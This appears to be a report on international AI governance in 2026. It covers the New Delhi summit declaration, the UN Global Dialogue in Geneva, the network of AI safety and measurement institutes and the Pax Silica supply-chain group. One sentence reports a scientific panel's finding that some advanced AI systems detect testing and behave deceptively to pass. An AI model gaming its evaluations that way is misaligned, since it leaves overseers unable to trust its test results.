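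The declaration covers seven subjects, from access to computing power to training workers, and mentions at least one voluntary initiative under each. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. The signatories mostly "take note of" these initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. For example, all 92 signatories took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for sharing AI resources, but only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it, according to Singh and colleagues.

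Three subjects show how little signing required compared with Bletchley or Paris.

The Bletchley signatories had warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They had also planned risk-based policies that would include tools for safety testing, as Computer Weekly reported. In the closest passage of the New Delhi declaration, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "risk" does not appear in the declaration.

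Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' text, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. Word counts are a crude measure, since a text can mention safety often and require nothing, but the change here looks deliberate. The working group on this subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing systems. The declaration's heading replaces "Safe" with "Secure", and a platform with a very similar description is called the "Trusted AI Commons".

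The Paris signatories had made sustainability a priority and tied their work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. In New Delhi, signatories recognised AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and stressed the importance of "energy efficient AI systems". Governments that disagree about climate policy can all support efficiency, because it saves money.

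The Paris signatories had reaffirmed plans for the UN dialogue and scientific panel. The New Delhi signatories promised to work alongside "existing international and other initiatives" while "respecting national sovereignty". Their text does not mention the United Nations or use the word "governance".

The declaration has almost no depth as Downs and colleagues define it, because a government could endorse it without changing a law, a budget or a plan. The Bletchley Declaration was also shallow, but its signatories at least agreed on what the danger was.

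### Why the United States, Britain and China could all sign

The United States, which had sent a vice-president to Paris and refused to sign there, sent a lower-ranking delegation to New Delhi and signed. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, led the delegation, which included two under-secretaries and the ambassador to India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

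In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and repeated that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI. He criticised the UN dialogue by name for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". Common Dreams, reporting on the speech, wrote that the United States would apparently not sign the declaration, but the United States signed it the next day.

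The signature is less surprising given that most of what Kratsios objected to in his speech is not in the declaration, which omits climate, equity, safety, global governance and the UN. He had also warned other countries against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The declaration is almost purely symbolic, but it does not require signatories to give up any self-determination.

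The declaration's emphasis on helping every country to "develop, adopt and deploy AI" also suited American exporters. Kratsios used the summit to announce new finance for developing countries that import American AI systems, a Tech Corps of volunteers to help run them, and a programme to bring foreign companies into American export packages. He called this a route to "sovereignty", meaning that a country would own and control the systems on its soil even if American companies had built them.

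Britain's signature is harder to explain. In 2025 it complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and had too little on national security. The New Delhi text left out governance and had only a few general phrases on security, so it was worse by Britain's own standards. Either Britain also had other reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, or it decided that the New Delhi text had too little in it to be worth refusing.

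Britain has also made the same choice as the United States at both summits, which fits the suspicion that it follows Washington. But every other G7 country endorsed the New Delhi text, so Britain would have needed a strong reason to be the only one that did not, regardless of what the United States did.

China had signed in Paris and had few reasons to refuse in New Delhi. The declaration supports national sovereignty, open-source AI and wider access for developing countries, all of which Beijing already promotes. A Chinese expert, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, also had some influence on the drafting. He served on the working group on resilience and efficiency and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026).

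### China's small delegation

China signed but sent few people. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation, which included officials from the foreign ministry and the embassy. He spoke at the plenary session on 19 February and presented President Xi Jinping's set of proposals, the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that China's delegation was smaller than its delegation in Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements. Perrigo (2026) went further in the TIME article *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, calling China "all but absent".

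China sent a vice-minister, addressed the plenary and endorsed the result, so "absent" is too strong a description. It had also sent a vice-minister to Bletchley, and hardly anyone called it absent then. The New Delhi delegation looked small mainly because China had sent a vice-premier to Paris a year earlier, and Chinese institutions had used that summit to launch a new AI safety network.

The simplest explanation is that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year holiday, which IAPS suggested as one possible reason. That would explain why so few Chinese companies and researchers came, since many people would have been with their families. It explains the choice of delegation leader less well, because a government can send a senior politician during a holiday if it cares enough.

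The other explanation is rivalry with India. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* mentioned both the holiday and the two countries' contentious but improving relations. The improvement makes rivalry a weaker explanation. Two weeks before the summit, IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India’s AI Summit amid improving ties* presented the planned visit as evidence of better relations and reported that the Indian embassy in Beijing had offered to arrange visas.

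A third possibility is that China wanted a quiet role at another country's event. IAPS cited reports from before the summit that Beijing aimed to observe and learn without dominating the conversation. Chen promoted the World AI Conference, which China would host in Shanghai later in the year, so Beijing had less need of India's summit. These explanations are compatible, and no Chinese official said publicly which applied.

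### Who came from the companies, and who withdrew

Company leaders were far more visible than in Seoul. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sundar Pichai of Google all attended, and DGA Group counted more than 100 senior executives. They had commercial reasons to come. India announced more than $200 billion in expected AI investment, and Perrigo described the chief executives as "in dealmaking mode".

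Two famous guests withdrew. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, cancelled just before the summit because of "ill health", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was due to speak and already in India. His foundation first insisted that he would attend, then announced that he would not, "to ensure the focus remains on the AI Summit's key priorities", *Shaastra* reported. That reason doesn't explain why his presence would have been a distraction.

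Apple stayed away altogether. *Shaastra* reported the explanation that Apple's absence was a strategic choice, not a snub to India, because the company treats AI as part of its products rather than a separate business. None of the three absences is good evidence about support for international cooperation on AI. Huang's reason was personal, Gates no longer runs a technology company, and Apple has never been one of the main developers of frontier models.

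### Open doors, except on the day the leaders came

Brookings reported that S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's information technology ministry, described open entry as part of a deliberate effort to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers. The government had also set up seven working groups, consulted groups of experts and accredited events run by outside organisations. Some civil society sessions were on the main programme.

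Critics of Bletchley had asked for much of this. CCG Delhi, a research centre at an Indian law university, ran one of the accredited events with the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups. More than 400 people came. The centre's researchers agreed that India had made space for civil society, but wrote that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted".

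The limits were clearest on the fourth day, 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the heads of the AI companies spoke. CCG Delhi reported that the organisers did not let civil society attend that day. Perrigo reported that a wider restriction on entry, imposed at short notice and apparently for security, left the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind speaking to a hall more than half empty.

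Security is a plausible reason for shutting people out when more than 20 national leaders are in one place, and the two accounts together suggest that civil society groups were not the only ones excluded. But the groups, which could talk to each other all week, missed the day when the most powerful people were there. According to Alanoca and Okolo, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, called this a paradox, given that the summit had dropped its invitation list. She spoke on the only all-women panel, which organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

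Nelson also criticised the dates, which coincided with the start of Ramadan and the Lunar New Year. This probably affected individuals more than governments. Egypt, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the declaration. An official can approve a text from home, but researchers and campaigners who could not travel had no comparable way to take part.

The draft of 10 February shows that the declaration's wording had been fixed for more than a week by the fourth day, so entry that day would not have given anyone influence over it. Groups that wanted to change the wording needed to be in the working groups or in contact with the officials drafting it. CCG Delhi found little connection between civil society's discussions and governments' decisions. The closed day deprived campaigners of publicity and conversations with leaders.

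Other groups objected to the programme itself. According to Tech Policy Press, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed the sessions and found that the emphasis on democratisation had not created more room for privacy, discrimination or other rights issues. The group's founding director, Gupta (2026), reported in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that homeless people had been forced from a main road in the days before the opening. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) contrasted the summit's language with the Indian state's harmful uses of AI.

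Some campaigners now doubted whether they should take part in the summits. The AI Now Institute, which had been on the guest list at Bletchley, asked before the New Delhi meeting, "Should we even engage?" It suggested that fights over the AI industry were more winnable at national and local level, and called many of the summit's consultation channels "box-checking". In 2023 campaigners had mostly complained that Britain would not let them in, but by 2026 the complaint was that attending made little difference.

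### Restored consensus or a weaker text?

The case that India restored a consensus rests on who signed. Britain and the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed alongside China, Russia and the rest of the G7. Singh and colleagues saw this as evidence that India had balanced differing approaches to AI, and that a country in the Global South could set the terms of a large international discussion. DGA Group also called the consensus significant.

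The case that India diluted the text rests on the declaration's content. IAPS called it "notably mild" and found that much of its language came from earlier UN resolutions. It contrasted the declaration with that week's speeches, in which Altman suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Fortune (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told TIME that "full global consensus on how to govern AI is a far cry from reality."

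The companies' promises became weaker too. Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI, agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that current models serve badly. Both commitments are useful, especially for people who do not speak English. But IAPS considered them a retreat from Seoul, where companies had promised to set limits on severe risk and to hold back models that exceeded them.

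The evidence better supports the second reading. Britain and the United States did not change their stated positions between Paris and New Delhi, but the text lost most of the passages that either government might have found difficult. The signatories did agree that more countries should be able to use and build AI, which matters to the many governments that had never signed a summit text before. The declaration does not discuss the dangers of frontier AI, so there is no evidence of renewed agreement on them.

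Elsewhere at the summit, Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, and a Chinese delegate took part in an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety. As in Paris, researchers could discuss severe risks at side events, but governments left those risks out of the main text.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that a wider consensus would have changed much. He told TIME that companies build frontier systems in the United States, to a lesser extent in China and "basically nowhere else", so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with the rest. This is a fair point about the most advanced models, but it applies less to how governments buy and use AI, which the other 88 countries on the list decide for themselves.

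### Geneva in 2027, and perhaps Abu Dhabi or Dubai after that

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host that meeting and hold its own in 2028, but CCG Delhi noted in March 2026 that neither plan had been confirmed.

The move to Geneva could reverse some of the broader participation India achieved. CCG Delhi's researchers expect that fewer campaigners and academics from developing countries may come unless the organisers make a dedicated effort to include them. Alanoca and Okolo pointed to visas and prices in one of the world's most expensive cities, and asked for financial support for those who need it most. Governments from the same countries would face the same costs in July 2026, when the United Nations opened its own dialogue in Geneva.

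## Geneva, July 2026: the United Nations dialogue open to every state

In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, counted how many countries took part in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven countries took part in every initiative and 118 took part in none, close to the figure France cited before the Paris summit. Even the New Delhi Declaration, with 90 countries, included fewer than half of the UN's 193 members.

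The advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

Under the resolution, governments and other participants meet once a year for up to two days in Geneva or New York, alongside another UN conference. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) lists the subjects they discuss, which include safety, human rights, open-source AI and gaps in the skills, data and computing power that countries need to use AI. The mandate excludes military uses. The two co-chairs write a summary afterwards, but delegates do not negotiate a declaration.

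The Dialogue therefore has to be judged differently from the summits. No host chooses which governments to invite, so an absent government cannot say it was left out. Governments also cannot refuse to sign the result, because none of them are asked to. The remaining evidence is whether a government came, whom it sent and whether it spoke.

### 163 delegations and an incomplete list of names

The dialogue opened on 6 July, and the United Nations later counted delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 of its 193 members sent nobody. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three legal scholars, puts the number at nearly 170 states. Secretary-General António Guterres had told the opening session that "193 nations" were stepping through the door together, according to United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript, and Brookings also wrote that all 193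 members had sat at the same table.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary counted more than 3,000 individual participants, while EJIL: Talk! gives a total of more than 4,200. One figure may count registrations and the other attendance, but neither source explains the difference.

Many more governments attended than the 100 or so in New Delhi, but attending was easy for many of them because most UN members keep permanent diplomats in Geneva, who needed no visa or hotel room.

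Britain published participant lists for Bletchley and Seoul, but no full list for Geneva appears to be public. The closest equivalent is the United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)*, a selection of names and titles that does not reliably show who led each delegation. It lists an assistant undersecretary for Bahrain, although Bahrain's minister gave the speech. It also omits the British minister who spoke and includes no American official.

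The list has seven heads of state or government, from Bulgaria, Estonia, Eswatini, Georgia, Luxembourg, Rwanda and Togo. The transcripts also include the president of Iceland and the head of Libya's Presidential Council. That makes nine, compared with at least 20 in New Delhi, and none of the nine leads a G7 country. The co-chairs counted more than 60 ministers, while India had counted 45 ministerial delegations.

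| Government | Representative | Rank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Li Lecheng | Industry and information technology minister | On the UN's list |
| Russia | Maksut Shadayev | Digital minister | On the UN's list |
| Germany | Karsten Wildberger | Digital minister | Spoke on 7 July |
| France | Anne Le Hénanff | Minister delegate for AI | On the UN's list |
| United Kingdom | Seema Malhotra | Minister for the Indo-Pacific and for equalities | Spoke on 7 July |
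| India | Kirti Vardhan Singh | Minister of state for external affairs | Spoke on 7 July |
| Japan | Yoichi Iida | Special adviser to a minister | On the UN's list |
| United States | Katie Strickland | White House senior adviser | Spoke on 7 July |

China sent a full minister, who ranked above the vice-ministers it had sent to Bletchley and New Delhi but below the vice-premier it had sent to Paris. Britain sent a foreign affairs minister, Malhotra, instead of a technology minister. She spoke mostly about development projects, such as AI tools in more than 40 African languages, and did not mention testing frontier models, which had been Britain's main cause at Bletchley.

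### Who took the floor

Each state had three minutes to speak, and leaders and regional groups had five. On 7 July, 26 states and the EU spoke in the government plenary, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Eleven of the 26 states were African, compared with three on the Bletchley list and one on the Seoul list. At least five more states had spoken the day before: El Salvador, Estonia, Georgia, Libya and Luxembourg. The chairs ran out of time and apologised to the governments still waiting.

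The organisers switched off any speaker's microphone when their time was up. In the transcript, the American speech breaks off at "We invite you to join us in fostering", and Somalia's also ends mid-sentence.

The number of speakers understates how many governments were represented, because some statements covered a whole group. The EU spoke for 27 states. The African Group also made a statement, as did the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. But a joint statement can omit issues that matter to individual members. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the Group of 77's text, and used this as evidence that the subject divides governments. Yet India, Indonesia and Mozambique, all members of the group, called for respect for human rights in their own speeches.

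### The vote on the scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity, though some work for companies that build AI, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus, which required only that no country force a vote.

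This vote is better evidence of a government's position than attendance in Geneva, because a delegation that voted had to choose in public. The vote also weakens the suspicion that Britain follows the United States on AI, because Britain did not join it in voting against the panel. However, 72 members recorded no position, and states miss UN votes for many reasons.

The panel presented its preliminary report on the first morning. Its members reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to Brookings. They also found that some advanced systems can detect when someone is testing them and behave deceptively to pass. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

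### Why the United States sent an adviser

The United States had publicly opposed the Dialogue. In September 2025, the day before its formal launch in New York, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS noted that the United States was absent from the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

Strickland's speech in Geneva was milder in tone but similar in substance. She said voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security that could adapt fast enough. She hoped exports of American AI would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". She did not mention the UN, whose role Kratsios had attacked.

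The American speaker was the only state representative in the 7 July plenary below the rank of minister or secretary of state. Her rank fits a government that wanted to be heard without appearing to endorse the forum. This alone is weak evidence, since the UN also lists only officials or envoys for Japan, Israel, Brazil, Mexico and Kenya. But together with the February vote and the content of her speech, it suggests that American policy had not changed.

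The United States gave no public reason for taking part. CSIS had pointed out that one aim of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, its main policy document on AI, is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Staying away from the Dialogue would have made that harder. In *Token diplomacy*, Capelouto (2026) described a "massive delegation" of Chinese officials and executives at AI for Good, a UN technology summit at the same venue that week, and reported that Trump administration officials were absent. That is true of the senior officials Capelouto meant, but Strickland did speak at the Dialogue.

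### Companies and campaigners

Anyone could apply to register, and more than 1,000 organisations took part. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, had asked for companies to participate "on equal footing with governments". Companies and campaigners could sign up to speak in the thematic sessions, but the government plenary was for states.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and a campaigner gave keynote speeches in the closing plenary, after the president of Iceland. Smith said that 27 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15 per cent in the Global South, and that the gap was growing. He called the UN's role "indispensable", which was much stronger support than the American government had offered. Microsoft has a commercial interest in wider AI use, but so do the American exporters that Strickland was promoting.

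The heads of the leading American AI developers stayed away, Capelouto reported, and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic is on the UN's list. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both gone to New Delhi in February, though, and France had invited executives from their companies to meet G7 leaders in June. Geneva was probably less worthwhile for them because it had fewer powerful leaders to meet and no binding decision to influence.

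Campaigners had more prominent roles than at Bletchley. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, urged governments in his keynote not to be afraid of "red lines". Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute joined the final panel. No trade unions appear on the UN's list or on those for Bletchley and Seoul, though the UN's list is only a selection.

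### Whom a government delegation represents

The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies. Most other groups put safety first.

Respondents could pick up to four themes from a list, according to the question as included in the OECD's own submission (OECD, 2026). A government could select both safety and capacity-building, so the result shows a difference in emphasis rather than a choice between the two. Responding was also voluntary, and the press release gives no figures for each group.

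Governments explained their priorities in their speeches. Malawi's minister said countries like his faced an "impossible choice" between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind. Uganda's minister said Africa had less than 1 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. Indonesia's minister summarised her government's position as "capacity before compliance".

Governments would also receive much of the help. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, and several African ministers and Pakistan's minister backed it. UN agencies had found that their existing AI projects mainly benefited public institutions. This gives officials an interest in capacity-building that a campaigner or researcher may not share, though the need is still real.

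The split could simply reflect the UN's membership, which is mostly developing countries. But the Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups from those countries, made its own demands in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asking for agreed "AI red lines" on uses that threaten human rights, democracy or society. One submission cannot represent the public in dozens of countries, but it shows that people in the Global South do not always share their governments' priorities.

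A delegation therefore represents a government's view of its country's interests, and 163 delegations are not evidence that the people and companies of those countries agree. Governments might keep returning to the UN for help with capacity, and the coalition could look very durable while doing little about the safety risks that most other respondents put first.

### What Geneva achieved

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four points on which the co-chairs found emerging agreement. These are that AI has great promise if countries build capacity and weigh the risks, that closing divides in infrastructure and skills takes sustained investment, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four is specifically about the safety of the most advanced systems, although Guterres had asked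 for common safety baselines for those systems in his opening speech.

Supporters valued the Dialogue mainly for who took part. At a private discussion that Brookings helped to run two weeks later, several participants were cautiously optimistic, and more than one called Geneva the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) finds practical value in a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Countries could start with shared definitions and compatible ways to report AI incidents. The paper acknowledges that this could not bind the United States or China, or compete with the groups each of them leads.

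Sceptics judged the dialogue mainly by its results. Others at the same discussion found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear. A post on EJIL: Talk! identified wider access to AI as the one theme likely to produce commitments, and found little in governments' statements about where they would deal with threats to peace and security. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had suggested the process aim for a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", but the four areas of agreement are much too general to be one.

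Both judgements are fair because they measure different things. The Geneva dialogue brought in governments that had taken no part in earlier AI initiatives, but none of them was asked to change a policy, so the result has no depth by Downs and colleagues' definition. Some governments did announce plans of their own. Germany said it would set up a national AI safety and security institute, and Bahrain said it was leading early work on a study for a global AI treaty.

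### New York in 2027, and a deadline after it

The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as co-chairs. Brookings reported that the General Assembly has so far authorised only this one more session, while the panel has a three-year term. Requests for the process to continue beyond Geneva appeared in more than 500 of the written submissions. Chatham House noted that a new secretary-general could not single-handedly abolish the Dialogue but could give it less priority.

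Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His proposal goes far beyond what governments agreed to in Geneva. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it, and the Dialogue meets for only two days, in New York, before the deadline. The United States, which voted against a panel that can only give advice, would also have to accept independent oversight.

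## Smaller groupings of states and companies

Some governments wanted more from cooperation on AI than a declaration backed by 90 countries or a two-day dialogue could provide. They formed smaller groups, most of them since late 2025, for purposes ranging from testing models to securing supplies of computer chips.

| Grouping | Began | Members | What members take on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | Joint tests and shared methods, all voluntary |
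| Pax Silica | December 2025 | 7 countries at first, then 23 and the EU by the end of June 2026 | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 countries | Membership of a permanent body in Shanghai |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | September 2026 | 22 countries and the European Commission at its start | Support for control of frontier AI |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

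### Ten members since San Francisco

The network that leaders had announced in Seoul first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute chaired the network, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute. All the member countries except Kenya had signed the Seoul leaders' texts. Germany and Italy had also signed but take part only through the EU.

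*The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Government of Canada, 2024) reproduces the mission statement of the network's members, which are technical bodies rather than ministries. The statement has four priorities: research on risks, common practices for testing, shared ways to interpret the results, and help for countries at every level of development. Each priority includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can share nothing without breaking a promise. The statement has no procedure for admitting new members, although a government would presumably need an institute or a similar office to take part.

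Before the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered the model's general knowledge, its handling of different languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. Small differences in method affected the results. This is a good reason for the network to exist, because two institutes that report different scores for the same model may only have tested it differently.

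| Meeting | Held alongside | Members recorded as present | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | None | All ten | Mission statement and first joint test |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Not stated | Second joint test |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | ICML, a machine learning conference | Nine, without Kenya | Third joint test, on AI agents |
| San Diego, December 2025 | NeurIPS, another such conference | Not stated | New name, with Britain as coordinator |
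| Seoul, July 2026 | ICML | Not stated | First guidance document |

*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (European Commission, 2025) gives the order of the joint tests. The third test covered agents, AI programs that plan and use tools with little supervision. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Australia's Department of Industry (2025) listed the nine members present in Vancouver but did not explain Kenya's absence. Kenya was still a member a year later. The members planned to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

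### From safety to measurement

In San Diego the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had also already dropped the word, becoming the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

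Two months later the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods so others can repeat the test, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

Participants did not settle whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. Some pointed out that not every test measures risk, and a test of general knowledge probably doesn't need such a theory. But the question was basic to the network, whose founders had set out to understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI.

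The group has still produced more usable work than most summits. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as help for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a suitable test, compare results fairly, get a model's best performance, and keep proper records.

By then three members had also published answers to some of the open questions, though none dealt with risk models. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to start from the decision that a test is meant to inform. Singapore's explained how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

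### Why Washington stayed and China is outside

The Trump administration rejected global governance of AI but stayed in the network, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST released it on 13 February, a week before Michael Kratsios spoke in New Delhi.

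These positions are compatible because no one in the network can tell the United States what to do, and membership gives American officials a chance to spread their own methods. NIST said that the points agreed in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts.

CAISI's influence at home is less certain. Brookings reported that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But in June President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. NIST has only a consultative role. The United States could therefore remain an active member of the network while agencies outside it do the most important American testing.

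China has never been a member of the network. There is no public evidence that it asked to join, and an invitation is unlikely because one American aim is to counter authoritarian influence. Without China, the members cannot compare methods with the government that has jurisdiction over DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

Researchers have a partial alternative in the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore held for the second time in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University among its contributors, along with a member of Japan's safety institute. They can discuss research there, which is easier than sharing the results of government tests.

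### Is the network steadier than the summits?

Measured by membership, the network has held together better than the summits. All ten founders were still members after 20 months. By contrast, 89 per cent of the Bletchley signatories signed the Seoul ministers' statement only six months later, and the United States and Britain then refused to sign in Paris. The network also survived a change of government in Washington, which is the hardest test any of these groups has faced.

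Its work helps to explain this, because technical staff meet at conferences that many of them would attend anyway and do not need a president or prime minister to endorse the result. Members also need no penalties to keep using shared test methods, since a member gains nothing from results that others cannot compare with their own.

The fact that members have stayed is weaker evidence here than it looks, because a government that loses interest can stop contributing without leaving, and nobody publishes a regular record of who contributed what. The group has also not grown beyond its original ten members, although NIST called them "initial". Germany could change that. It announced in Geneva that it would set up its own institute, and it may want a separate seat.

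The purpose has also narrowed. Testing and guidance are clearly still part of the work, but research on risks became less prominent after the name changed. Governments have kept cooperating on measuring advanced AI, but it is less clear that they would agree on what to do if a measurement showed danger.

### Pax Silica and its core of ten

The United States has put more diplomatic effort into its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with the AI supply chain, including minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates had joined by early May 2026.

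Ten more partners joined around the group's second summit, held in Washington in late June. Five were Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the others were Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. This brought the total to 24, made up of 23 countries and the EU. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August.

Governments join by signing the non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration*, in practice at Washington's invitation. Signatories affirm a "shared commitment" to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognise that trustworthy AI systems matter for their safety. The group's main practical offer so far is a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. In July the State Department invited bids for projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each.

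The group deals with supply chains rather than frontier AI safety, but its American leader has also used it to argue about regulation. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In Paris, JD Vance had drawn a similar contrast between opportunity and safety. Helberg acknowledged dangers but described them as threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity.

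Members had their own reasons for joining. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) explains the EU's signature in terms of secure chip supplies, business opportunities and technological sovereignty. Participants in the discussion that Brookings helped to run in July said that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models. They had reason to worry, because in June the US Department of Commerce had made Anthropic disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States.

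Several of the same participants questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap. The group tripled in size in six months, but it did so by asking members to sign a general text, so its growth does not yet show that they will do anything difficult together.

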